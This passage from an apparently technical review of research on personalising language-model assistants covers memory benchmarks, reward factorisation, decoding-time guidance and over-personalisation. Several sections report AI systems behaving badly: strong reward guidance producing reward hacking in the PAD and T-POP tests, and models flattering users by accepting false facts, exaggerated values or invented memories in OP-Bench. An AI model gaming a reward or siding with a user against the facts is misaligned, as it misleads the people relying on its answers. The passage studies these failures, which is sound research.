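In PersonaMem-v2, accuracy averaged 40.1 per cent for stable preferences and 35.4 per cent for changed ones, but the second figure varied by about ten points either way, too much to establish a difference. Models had more trouble when the history included other people's preferences, for example in a message that someone else wrote. They handled users' own preferences correctly 42.1 per cent of the time but distinguished other people's from them only 17.5 per cent of the time. If the new user asks for help replying to her brother, who loves long explanations, a poor extraction step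 could store his preference as hers.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that starts from more than a million real events, such as likes, saves and skipped posts, on Meta's social media over 30 days. To protect privacy, the source dataset pools about ten people with similar interests and resamples their events into artificial users. The benchmark includes 200 of these users. GPT-5.5 then wrote posts, chatbot conversations and calendars to match. The average history has about 400,000 tokens.

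The benchmark separates lasting preferences from short-term intents, such as an interest in hotels before a trip. Each explicit act that supports a preference or intent, such as a like, counts one point, and each implicit one counts half a point. A lasting preference enters the user's profile only after 20 points of explicit evidence or 50 of implicit evidence, while a short-term intent needs 3 points. The system must then make recommendations after the intent has expired, or after the user has moved to another city without saying so. It can see only events from before the question. Thirty days is too short to show how someone's tastes develop over years, though it is long enough to plan a trip.

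Jiang and colleagues report that memory modules made the models much more efficient, but that a memory the model repeatedly rewrites tends to lose information from the middle of a long history. The good result for compact memory in PersonaMem-v2 may therefore not hold for longer histories, since the history there was less than a tenth as long and needed only eight rewrites. Memory also made some models more likely, and others less likely, to bring up personal details where they did not belong.

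Another way to update a profile is to revise it when it leads to a wrong prediction. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (Wu, 2026) describes IRIS, which uses the written profile to predict what the user will do next. If the error exceeds a threshold, a language model changes the parts of the profile that seem responsible. A second threshold limits how far the profile's meaning may move in one update, so that one session of unusual behaviour does not rewrite it.

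Wu tested this on 100 people from a Reddit forum where members judge whether someone behaved badly. A model given a profile built from each person's other posts predicted that person's verdict 61 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a model given no information about the person and 56 per cent for one that retrieved their past posts. With 100 people the standard error is about five points, so these differences could easily be noise. In a smaller pilot study, retrieving past records gave better predictions of users' behaviour than using the profile. The idea is reasonable but has little evidence so far.

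### Finding where a preference was lost

PersonaMem-v3 covers the newest models in these studies, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. None of the studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced in September 2026. The percentages above are therefore a poor guide to how often a current assistant will fail. They also come almost entirely from invented users.

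To find out why an assistant ignored a user's preference, a developer needs to look at the memory store and at the exact prompt that produced the bad answer. Suppose a user has said she likes short answers but gets six paragraphs about mortgages. The answer looks the same whether the system never saved her remark or had it in the prompt. Asking the assistant whether she likes short answers will not distinguish these cases, because that question may retrieve an entry that the question about mortgages missed.

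| Fault | How to recognise it | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Not stored | The store has no entry for the preference in any wording. | Extract preferences from requests about other subjects, and record whose preference each one is. |
| Not retrieved | The store has the entry, but the prompt for the failed request does not. | Put preferences that apply to most answers in every prompt, and search for the rest by the situations they affect as well as by topic. |
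| Retrieved but unused | The prompt contains the preference, and the answer ignores it. Repeat the request with the preference as one plain sentence. | If the plain sentence works, store short facts instead of passages. If it fails, try a reminder, a stronger model or guided decoding. |
| Out of date | The answer follows an entry that a later conversation contradicts. | Keep dates, and mark which preferences are temporary. |

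## Guiding generation with a reward fitted to the user

The new user may get six paragraphs even when the prompt plainly states her preferences. She may also have tastes that show in her choices but that she has never put into words, so the system cannot add them to the prompt. In either case, the system can score possible answers for her and use the scores to influence what the model writes. This requires a reward that fits her after about ten choices and a way to apply it during generation.

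### Describing a user with a few weights

Training a separate reward model for one person takes far more than ten choices. When Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, tried it, the model needed over 500 comparisons from a single user to reach full performance. Their own method, PReF, assumes that people's tastes differ in a small number of ways. A few base rewards, the same for everyone, score each answer, and each user has one weight per base reward:

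reward for this user = weight 1 × base reward 1 + weight 2 × base reward 2 + ...

Suppose one base reward gives a point for brevity and a second gives a point for a worked example. The table shows how they would score three explanations of compound interest.

| Answer | Brevity | Worked example | Reward for the new user (weights 1 and 1) | Reward for someone who wants detail (weights −1 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
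| Six paragraphs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Brief, with a worked example | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The system finds a new user's weights by logistic regression on the pairs of answers she has compared. For each pair, the inputs are the differences between the two answers' scores on every base reward. The Bradley–Terry formula turns any set of weights into a probability for each of her choices, and the regression finds the weights that make her actual choices most likely.

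Suppose she makes ten choices. In five pairs the answers differ only in length, and she picks the brief one four times. The best-fitting weight for brevity is ln(4/1), or 1.39, which predicts a brief choice 80 per cent of the time. In the other five pairs only one answer includes an example, the answers are otherwise the same, and she picks the one with the example every time. The best-fitting weight for examples is infinite, because a larger weight always makes those five choices more likely. PReF avoids this by penalising each weight in proportion to its square. If the penalty is half the square, the weights are 0.68 for brevity and 1.18 for examples. Rounding both to 1 gives the rewards in the table.

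The base rewards are learned from the choices of many earlier users. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange these choices in a grid, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, and look for weights and base rewards that reproduce it. Many solutions fit equally well (doubling every base reward and halving every weight gives the same predictions), so they start from a standard matrix decomposition and penalise large weights here too. Nobody has to name the base rewards in advance. Given the answers at the two ends of each main direction in one dataset, GPT-4 produced labels such as informal against formal and concise against elaborate, close to the traits the researchers had used to create the data.

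This procedure needs several users to have judged the same pair of answers, which is rare in real datasets, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models make the choices. One dataset has 84 invented users with two traits each, such as concise and humorous. The other uses the self-descriptions of 1,500 real people from PRISM, a project that collected people's preferences among chatbot answers, but a language model playing those people made most of the choices. For the invented users, PReF's answers beat those of the unguided model 77 per cent of the time after five choices, 83 per cent after ten and 85 per cent after twenty.

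PReF also selects the pairs it shows, favouring those where the user's weights leave the most doubt about which answer has the higher reward. Fifteen pairs selected this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. This gain is much larger than UserAlign's gain with real people, perhaps because simulated users choose more consistently.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum of base rewards but requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so a user's reward is a weighted average of the base rewards. This keeps the weights finite without a penalty, even if the user always chooses the same way. However, brevity can't have a negative weight, so the model can only describe a user who dislikes brief answers if another base reward favours long ones. The new user's weights would be 0.5 and 0.5, which halves all her rewards, so β would have to double to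 have the same effect.

### Users whom the weights miss

The new user's ten choices can help only if some base reward depends on what she cares about. Suppose none depends on whether an answer includes a worked example, because earlier users never compared answers that differed in this way. The brief answer then gets the same reward with or without an example. If the model is three times as likely to write the version without an example, it stays three times as likely at every β, and her five choices in favour of examples look like noise.

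More base rewards would capture more tastes, but each one adds a weight to estimate. With 40 choices per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six base rewards on the PRISM data. Six may be enough for most of what simulated users disagree about, but the method can't adapt to an unusual preference that its base rewards don't capture.

Preferences that depend on each other or on the subject are also hard to represent with a sum. The new user might want an example only if the answer stays short, or might want a short answer about interest rates and a long one about a diagnosis. Her weights are the same for every question, so the model can represent such a preference only if one of the base rewards already changes in the same way. A base reward can do this because it takes the question as input, but only if it learned this from the earlier users' choices.

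Users who were not in the training data are harder to fit. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) compares methods on simulated users with very diverse tastes. PReF scored 94.4 for users it had trained on and 81.1 for new ones. LoRe scored 88.6 for new users, and a single reward model trained on everyone's pooled data scored 90.5. The paper's own method reached 95.1, so the weakness may lie in how PReF and LoRe estimate the weights rather than in using weights. The pooled model's score above 90 also suggests that these users, though described as diverse, agree on most pairs.

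### From rewards to text

Suppose the deployed model writes the six paragraphs with probability 0.6, the brief answer with probability 0.3, and the brief answer with an example with probability 0.1. At β = 1, the calculation with the reweighting formula is

six paragraphs: 0.6 × exp(0) = 0.600  
brief: 0.3 × exp(1) = 0.815  
brief, with an example: 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.739

and dividing by the total of 2.154 gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The next table adds the result at β = 3. Its last two columns show what happens if the system instead samples several complete answers and returns the one with the highest reward.

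| Answer | Reward | Original probability | β = 1 | β = 3 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six paragraphs | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Brief | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Brief, with an example | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

Drawing more samples has much the same effect as raising β, and 16 samples come close to β = 3. Neither can produce an answer the model never writes, but adding a sentence to the prompt might, because it changes the probabilities the formula starts from.

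Sampling whole answers only requires a service that returns text, but the system has to write all 16 answers before the user sees one. Token-level methods write a single answer and change the token probabilities at each step. This is hard because the reward applies to a finished answer. Imagine that answers with a worked example always start with "Suppose" and all others start with "Compound", and that the model originally gives these words probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. To match the β = 1 column, the system has to raise the probability of "Suppose" to 0.34 before there is any example to score. It therefore needs to estimate how much the user will like the answers that each token leads to. This estimate is called a value in reinforcement learning.

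### How a large β exploits errors in the reward

A reward fitted to ten choices will be wrong about some answers. Suppose there is a 0.001 probability that the model writes a terse reply with a muddled calculation, which lowers the long answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.599. The user would rate this reply 0, but her fitted reward for it is 4 because it is extremely short and full of numbers.

At β = 1, the muddled reply has a probability of 2.5 per cent. At β = 3, guidance multiplies its original probability of 0.001 by exp(12), about 163,000, and after normalisation its probability is 78 per cent. Her true reward averages 0.5 with no guidance, 1.04 at β = 1 and 0.41 at β = 3, so strong guidance leaves her worse off than none. Choosing from sixteen samples is safer in this case, because they include the muddled reply only 1.6 per cent of the time and the system can't choose an answer it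 hasn't sampled.

Two token-level methods show this pattern in tests. In *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), scores for helpfulness and harmlessness rose and then fell as β increased. In *T-POP*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several strengths of guidance with three models. Scores peaked at a strength of 1 and fell at 2 and 5. They attribute the decline to reward hacking, where a system raises the reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure. The scores came from a separate reward model, so the decline would not have been visible in the reward that guided the text.

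Drawing more samples can also lead to a worse choice if the reward doesn't measure what the user wants. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* used four general-purpose reward models to choose among up to 64 answers. On long questions, even the best reward model never did better than taking the first sample. These models give higher scores to answers that people in general would like, so each extra sample is another chance to pick a generally good answer that is wrong for this user.

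### Steering towards a preference the user can name

PAD starts from a written preference, such as "humorous", and needs no choices from the user. It separates the features of a text from the weights a user puts on them, as PReF does, but it works on individual tokens. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected future reward is a weighted sum too:

value of a token for a user = the user's weights × expected total of each feature if the answer continues from that token

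The expected features do not depend on the user, so PAD can learn them once and combine them with any new set of weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss from this shortcut. The bound grows with the distance between the new user's weights and the nearest weights seen in training, so the guarantee is weaker for a user unlike anyone in the training data.

The personalised reward model is a trained copy of Llama 3 8B. Training first holds the weights fixed while the model learns features from preference pairs, then freezes the features while an added layer learns to turn a written preference into weights. When the system writes an answer, it repeats three steps for each token:

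1. The deployed model proposes its ten most probable next tokens.
2. The reward model compares each token's probability before and after its training, and weights the differences for this user.
3. The system adds β times the result to the log of the token's original probability and picks the token with the highest total.

The same reward model worked with five deployed models without retraining. On one NVIDIA H100 processor, writing an answer took two to three times as long and used about 17 gigabytes of extra memory.

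Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared PAD with nine other methods, including prompting and several that fine-tune or merge models. GPT-4 judged the answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, one preference at a time. PAD's average win rate over the unguided model was 84 per cent on one set of questions and 80 per cent on another, compared with 78 and 75 per cent for a prompt that stated the preference. When the system had to satisfy all three preferences at once, PAD's win rates were 78 and 69 per cent, and the prompt's were 76 and 60 per cent.

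PAD's gains are uneven. On the first set of questions, the average score from reward models rose from 0.32 to 1.28, but humour accounted for 84 per cent of the increase. On the second set, with all three preferences active, GPT-4 preferred PAD's answers for helpfulness only 43 per cent of the time, so the guidance made the answers funnier but less helpful. PAD did beat prompting on preferences that were not in its training data, such as "expert" and "creative". The study involved no human subjects, and its answers were at most 128 tokens long, too short to show whether PAD could stop a model from writing six paragraphs.

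*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) avoids training a reward model. The user describes the preference in a short prompt, and Amulet treats each token as a small online learning problem, adjusting the model's probabilities in several steps that each build on the last. Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe the extra time as negligible because a formula gives the result of each step directly.

Amulet's effect depends heavily on the preference. With Mistral 7B, a reward model's average score for "sycophantic" answers rose from 0.35 with a plain prompt to 0.55 with Amulet. For "formal", "pleasant" and "complex" answers, the gains were 0.02 or 0.03, and an earlier training-free method called Linear Alignment did as well or slightly better. *Amulet* also reports that some scores for Qwen2 7B fell. On one set of questions, its answers scored 0.33 for complexity with Amulet and 0.37 with no guidance.

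Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPer*, steer with a small classifier. The user chooses from six styles: elementary level, PhD level, concise, verbose, playful and harsh. The classifier estimates how likely the text is to belong to each style if a given token comes next, and the system multiplies this into the token's probability:

new probability of a token ∝ original probability × P(style given the text so far and this token)^α

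The exponent α acts like β. CLIPer's classifier estimates the probabilities for all tokens and all six styles in one pass, whereas a straightforward classifier would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary. CLIPer's classifier has 160 million parameters, and the model it guides has 7 billion.

If a user chooses several styles, CLIPer multiplies their probabilities, which assumes that the styles are independent. One classifier can therefore handle every combination of six styles. Su and colleagues checked the independence assumption by scoring texts for every style. Opposites such as concise and verbose had strong negative correlations, but users would not combine them. Most other pairs were weakly correlated.

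However, the design conflicts with the independence assumption because the six probabilities for a text always add up to 1, so raising the probability of one style lowers the total for the others. If the classifier gives a text 0.9 for concise and 0.1 for playful, the product is 0.09, while a text with 0.5 for each gets 0.25. Rewarding a balance between two styles is reasonable, but no text can score close to 1 for both. The new user's preferences would also break the assumption, since a worked example makes a brief answer longer.

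For one style, CLIPer beat the model given no preference in 83 per cent of comparisons, but beat a prompt that named the style in only 53 per cent. Against prompting, it won 50 per cent of comparisons with two styles and 53 per cent with three. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4o-mini preferred CLIPer to prompting 52 per cent of the time even at an α of 0.05, where the classifier hardly changes the probabilities. This suggests that CLIPer's own prompt also named the style. If so, the prompt probably accounts for most of the 83 per cent.

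CLIPer did better when six doctoral students compared its answers with prompted ones on 50 questions. They preferred CLIPer's 65.3 per cent of the time. But they were judging which answer was more elementary, playful and concise, so the result measures how well the answers matched a requested style, not the students' own tastes.

### Learning the reward from live choices

T-POP is for a user who has provided neither a description nor a history. Each time she asks a question, the system writes two answers and she picks one. A small neural network learns her reward from all her choices so far and guides the generation of the next two answers. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

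To write one of the two answers, the system picks the tokens that look best under its current estimate of the user's reward. To write the other, it adds a bonus to tokens whose reward is uncertain, so that her choice will teach it more. This approach comes from duelling bandits, a family of methods for learning from repeated comparisons while still offering good options. After enough choices, the system stops asking her to compare answers and writes only the one that looks best.

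The score of a token in T-POP is

score = probability of the token + ω × reward of the text so far with this token added

where ω sets the strength of the guidance. This adds the reward to the probability, whereas the reweighting formula multiplies. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.001. With ω = 1, the unlikely token wins if its reward is 0.9 higher. Under the reweighting formula with β = 1, it would need a reward 6.8 higher just to draw level. T-POP considers only the model's most probable tokens, which limits the damage, but an error in the reward can still push it to a token that the model considers very unlikely.

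In the experiments, GPT-4o simulated a user with a fixed preference for creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. When the user preferred concise answers, scores rose sharply over the first 20 choices, peaked between 40 and 60, then held steady or fell slightly. Qu and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason. Twenty choices are twice what PReF needed, probably because T-POP learns each user's reward from scratch, while PReF starts from base rewards learned from other users. A real user would also have to read 40 answers to make those 20 choices, although the answers would be to questions she wanted to ask anyway.

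A reward model scored T-POP's answers an average of 28.0 per cent higher than Amulet's with Qwen2 7B and 19.9 per cent higher with Mistral 7B. The two methods scored level on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose T-POP's answers over those of the unguided model in 94.2 per cent of comparisons.

The same tests included a prompt that stated the preference, which won 88.6 per cent on average. For conciseness, T-POP and the prompt both won 87.9 per cent. T-POP had to discover the preference from the user's choices, so matching the prompt is a good result for a user who can't say what she wants. A user who can say "keep it short" gains nothing from making 20 comparisons, by this measure. But the reward model scored T-POP's concise answers higher, at 0.60 against about 0.45 for the prompt, so the size of the benefit depends on how the answers are judged.

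### Choosing among finished answers

Shenfeld and colleagues could not change GPT-4o's weights for their study with real people, so they had it write many revisions of its default answer in random combinations of styles. They then used PReF to pick the revision with the highest reward for each participant. The 28 volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. The system learned each volunteer's weights from their first 15 choices. In the next 15, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default answer and PReF's selection, without knowing that the purpose had changed.

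The volunteers preferred the selected answers 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6), but some nearly always preferred them while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues think the base rewards, which they had learned from seven traits of invented users, may have missed what the second group cared about.

The study did not compare PReF's selections with revisions chosen for someone else, so part of the 67 per cent could come from revising the answer at all. In UserAlign's experiments, people preferred a randomly selected answer to the default less than half the time. If the same is true of GPT-4o's revisions, most of the gain comes from fitting the person.

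*Rethinking Personalized Generation* found in its tests that scoring a large pool of answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much computation as writing them. The paper replaces the reward model with a ranking model of 1 to 30 million parameters. As the language model writes an answer, it turns the question, the user's profile and the answer into lists of numbers. The ranking model computes a score from the last list for each of the three texts, so no model has to process the text again. The ranking model learns no weights for individual users, because the information about them comes from the profile.

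To train the ranking model, the system generates 64 answers to each prompt and scores how closely each matches what the user actually wrote, such as a journalist's headline for an article. The score is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The ranking model learns to predict this score from the three lists.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 7B to generate text for nine datasets, including headlines, long answers and explanations of recommendations. An ideal selector that could see the user's own text kept finding better matches as the number of samples rose to 64. The best general-purpose reward model achieved at most 23 per cent of the ideal selector's gain, and under 12 per cent on eight of the datasets. The small ranking model beat all four general-purpose models on every dataset. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did better,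 but the 30-million-parameter version kept 45 to 94 per cent of its gain and scored a pool in about one ten-thousandth of the time.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* concludes that the language model can already write well-fitted answers and that the hard part is picking them out. The ideal selector's results overstate how well-fitted those answers are, because some of the 64 samples will share more words with the user's text by luck. The best of the 64 answers by ROUGE-L was also the best by BLEU, another measure of word overlap, in only 12 to 37 per cent of cases. A good part of the possible gain may therefore be out of reach for any selector that can't see the text in advance. The ranking model also did best by BLEU, which it was not trained on, so it has learned more than the details of one measure, but no user judged the answers.

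The ranking model can also guide a single answer while the language model generates it. When the prediction of the next token is uncertain, the system calculates which change to the network's internal numbers would raise the predicted score, and shifts the token probabilities in that direction. On both short texts, such as headlines, and long answers, this worked on average about as well as choosing from two to four samples, while generating only one. But it did worse than an ordinary sample on news headlines, and it beat the best of 64 samples only on rewriting tweets.

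### Guidance compared with a sentence in the prompt

The natural alternative to all these methods is to state the preference in the prompt, which needs no reward and hardly any extra computation. The table shows win rates against the same model without personalisation. The rows use different questions and judges, so only the two figures within each row are comparable. The Amulet figures come from the tests in *T-POP*.

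| Method | What the user provides | Extra computation | With guidance | With a prompt | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 5 to 10 choices | A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters | 77–80% | 62% | A language model playing the user |
| PAD | A written preference | 2 to 3 times as long, 17 GB of memory | 80–84% | 75–78% | GPT-4 |
| Amulet | A written preference | Several adjustments per token | 89% | 89% | GPT-4o |
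| T-POP | 20 to 60 choices | A reward for every candidate token, and two answers while learning | 94% | 89% | GPT-4o |

PReF has the widest margin in the table, and it is the only method there tested against prompts that real people wrote for themselves, in this case PRISM participants describing how they wanted a chatbot to behave. People may leave a lot out of such descriptions, and ten choices could reveal what is missing. But a language model playing each participant made the choices that PReF learned from, and a language model also judged the results. PReF could therefore have adapted to a model's portrayal of these people, while the prompts came from the people themselves. The study with 28 volunteers did not compare PReF with a prompt, so it doesn't show which method real users would prefer.

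The tests of PAD, Amulet, T-POP and CLIPer used only preferences that a user could type in a few words. Such preferences suit prompting best, yet guidance still did somewhat better on average in most of the tests. Su and colleagues argue that prompting would struggle with preferences that people reveal in their choices but can't describe. This is plausible, and it is the best reason to fit a reward, but their own experiments used only preferences that can be named. The four methods guided models that had at most 8 billion parameters and are now at least two years old, so it is unknown whether guidance would help a current model that follows instructions more reliably.

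All the token-level methods need the model's token probabilities, and the ranking model also needs the network's internal values. A developer can get both from a model with downloadable weights. If a commercial service returns only text, the developer has to choose among finished answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

Prompting also works well with choosing among several samples. If adding "Keep it short and show me the sum" to the prompt raises the probability of a brief answer with an example from 0.1 to 0.5, four samples will include at least one such answer 94 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent.

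## Deciding when a known preference should not shape the answer

All the methods so far try to make a model follow a preference more closely. Suppose they work, and the assistant gives the new user short explanations with a worked example whenever she asks about money. She then asks for help with a letter to a colleague whose father has died. A short letter may suit her, but it should not include a worked example. An assistant over-personalises when it lets a known preference shape an answer to which that preference is irrelevant or harmful.

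### Ignore it, let it inform the answer, or let it govern

Suppose a user's profile says that she is vegetarian. If she asks whether it will rain tomorrow, the assistant should ignore this preference. If she asks where to take six friends for dinner, the assistant should consider it, suggesting some places with good vegetarian dishes and others that her friends would like. If she tells the assistant to order her lunch, it should treat the preference as a requirement and order nothing with meat.

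In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) call these three roles Ignore, Support and Dominate. In their opening example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help her sleep. The memory system retrieves this preference because it and the request are both about music, and the model recommends fast tracks.

The RPEval benchmark pairs everyday requests with preferences. For each request, a language model wrote preferences that ought to play each of the three roles. People checked over 1,000 of the 8,255 pairs and agreed on 92 per cent before discussion. The test set contains 953 pairs. The models being tested were told to judge whether each preference applied and had to name its role. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

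| | Should ignore | Should inform | Should govern | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 51% |

The models were worst at recognising irrelevant preferences. When a prompt contained three to eight preferences, people judged 93 per cent of individual preferences correctly, while the models judged 39 to 56 per cent correctly. People judged every preference in a prompt correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 6 per cent for the models.

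Feng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, which their results only partly support. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model did worst when the prompt contained a single preference.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, uses the wording of the request as evidence:

P(what she wants, given the request and memory) ∝ P(she would word it this way, if she wanted that) × P(she wants that, given memory)

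Suppose the new user wants short answers 80 per cent of the time, and now writes "Take me through everything that affects my mortgage rate." Suppose also that she words requests this way 2 per cent of the time when she wants a short answer and 30 per cent when she wants a long one.

short: 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016  
long: 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.060  
P(short) = 0.016 / 0.076 ≈ 0.21

The assistant should therefore set the stored preference aside for this request. A language model can't supply such probabilities reliably, so RP-Reasoner uses ranks. For each thing the user might want, the model generates the request she would ideally have written, then ranks the possibilities by how closely these requests match her actual one. It also ranks them by how plausible they are given the stored information about her, and picks the one with the lowest sum of ranks.

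On RPEval's requests with several preferences, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 24 per cent of answers, compared with 7 per cent for step-by-step reasoning. Feng and colleagues also tested RP-Reasoner on cases where a commercial assistant had answered badly, and report that it fixed about 80 per cent of them. A plain prompt handled every preference correctly in 48 per cent of the same cases, so the improvement is smaller than the 80 per cent figure suggests. Adding a reminder to judge relevance lowered the plain prompt's result to 13 per cent.

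### Three ways to overuse what the system knows

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) divides over-personalisation into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. Sycophancy here means siding with the user even when that makes the answer less accurate or balanced. The benchmark has 1,700 questions for 20 users, whose histories come from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations between pairs of people.

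Some of the irrelevance questions have nothing to do with the user's history, as when someone who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Others only appear related to it, such as a basketball player's question about how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover quickly. An answer about basketball would not help the friend.

In the sycophancy questions, the user invites the model to accept a false fact, an exaggerated value or an invented memory. For example, an engineer at an electric-car company claims that electric cars always produce zero emissions. Another user asks whether the assistant remembers a year abroad in Germany that the user never mentioned.

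The repetition score is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers to many different questions about one interest. This could penalise consistency that a user wants. A judge model grades the other two failures. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores, with 100 being the best.

| Memory system | Unrelated question | Seemingly related question | Variety of answers | False fact | Exaggerated value | Invented memory |
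|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 68.5 |
| Passage retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 43.4 | 26.8 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 22.2 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 47.6 | 22.3 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 44.4 | 23.4 |

Across six models, adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. Hu and colleagues kept a question only if reviewers found the answer written with memory inappropriate compared with the one written without it, so these figures are not everyday failure rates. Memory is also not the only cause of failure, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored just 26.4 on invented memories with no memory system.

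Hu and colleagues trace the problem to retrieval and attention. The memory systems returned entries even for unrelated questions, though most of these entries were poor matches. A system could discard poor matches, but that wouldn't help with questions that only seem related, because their matches are strong. MemU's entries had an average similarity of about 0.8 to those questions.

Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes as the model writes the next one. Per token, the memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. A test by Feng and colleagues provides more direct evidence that a memory can change the answer, which high attention alone does not prove. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, an irrelevant preference made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more probable, pushing the answer towards a party-like style and away from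 what the user wanted.

Five methods of filtering or condensing the memories before the model answers helped only to a limited extent. The most effective methods raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0 per cent, but often reduced the model's recall of facts about the user, by up to 8.5 per cent. The methods that preserved recall raised scores by at most 6.7 per cent. No combination came close to the score without memory.

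A developer who chooses a memory system by its recall may end up with a model that applies preferences where it shouldn't more often. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS had higher recall than plain passage retrieval on LoCoMo (77.9 versus 48.7) but a lower overall score on OP-Bench (41.9 versus 56.0).

### When people judge answers that use their own memories

People differ in whether they welcome personal references in an answer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to generate a profile of themselves and a list of their recent questions. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month. For each question, the system retrieved nine memories, and GPT‑5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with them and one without. The researchers varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories.

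| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

If the 821 judgements were split about evenly among the three instructions, only the margin in the last row is clearly larger than chance. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the instruction. With the middle instruction, participants preferred the answer with memories 48 per cent of the time for Claude and 44 per cent for GPT‑5.2, but only 31 per cent for Gemini. They preferred Gemini's answer without memories 60 per cent of the time.

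The researchers showed each participant the 15 out of 100 questions where memory changed the answer most. The results therefore cover cases where memory makes a large difference, which may be a minority of everyday requests.

Automatic judges chose personalised answers far more often than people did. On the 291 pairs where participants had a clear preference, people chose the answer generated with memories 45 per cent of the time. GPT‑5.2, as judge, chose it 67 per cent of the time, and an existing reward model with access to the memories chose it 81 per cent of the time. Training an assistant on such scores would lead it to overuse memory.

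The researchers then trained a reward model on the participants' choices. A language model read examples of these choices and proposed criteria that might explain them, which the researchers reduced to about a dozen. Each criterion gives a number x that compares the two answers, and logistic regression finds its weight w:

P(prefers the answer with memories) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same function that turns a gap between two rewards into a probability in the Bradley–Terry formula. Raising a criterion by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by exp(w). The relevance of the memories to the question had a weight of 0.386, which multiplies the odds by 1.47. Unwarranted assumptions about the user had a weight of −0.201, which multiplies them by 0.82. More headings and greater length, which are unrelated to memory, had the largest effects, multiplying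 the odds by 1.91 and 1.77 respectively.

The reward model correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of clear preferences among held-out participants. GPT‑5.2 correctly predicted 58.1 per cent, and always choosing the answer without memories would have been right 55.0 per cent of the time. The reward model may be close to the limit, since people who had expressed a clear preference chose the same side only 74 per cent of the time three days later. Without the criteria about memory, its accuracy fell to 67.0 per cent, so most of its advantage comes from general features such as length and headings.

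*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses the same weights for everyone, so it too models pooled preferences. It would favour a longer answer with more headings for the new user, who wants a shorter one with fewer. Fitting weights to her own choices, as PReF does, could correct this if she made enough of them. The relevance criterion is useful even without individual weights, because a system can compute it before answering and leave the memories out if the score is low.

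### Adapting the answer without agreeing with the user

Suppose the new user writes, "I'm taking an interest-only mortgage because it's cheaper overall, right?" She wants a short answer with a calculation, and the assistant can give one while disagreeing with her. On a loan of 200,000 at 5 per cent over 25 years, she would pay 250,000 in interest and still owe the 200,000. With an ordinary repayment mortgage, she would pay about 151,000 in interest and owe nothing at the end. Her preferences determine the length and form of the answer, but they don't affect which loan is cheaper.

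In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish between the two. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot built on GPT‑4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, averaging 90 questions and about 34,000 tokens of conversation each. The researchers then gave models new requests along with either these conversations or a memory profile extracted from them.

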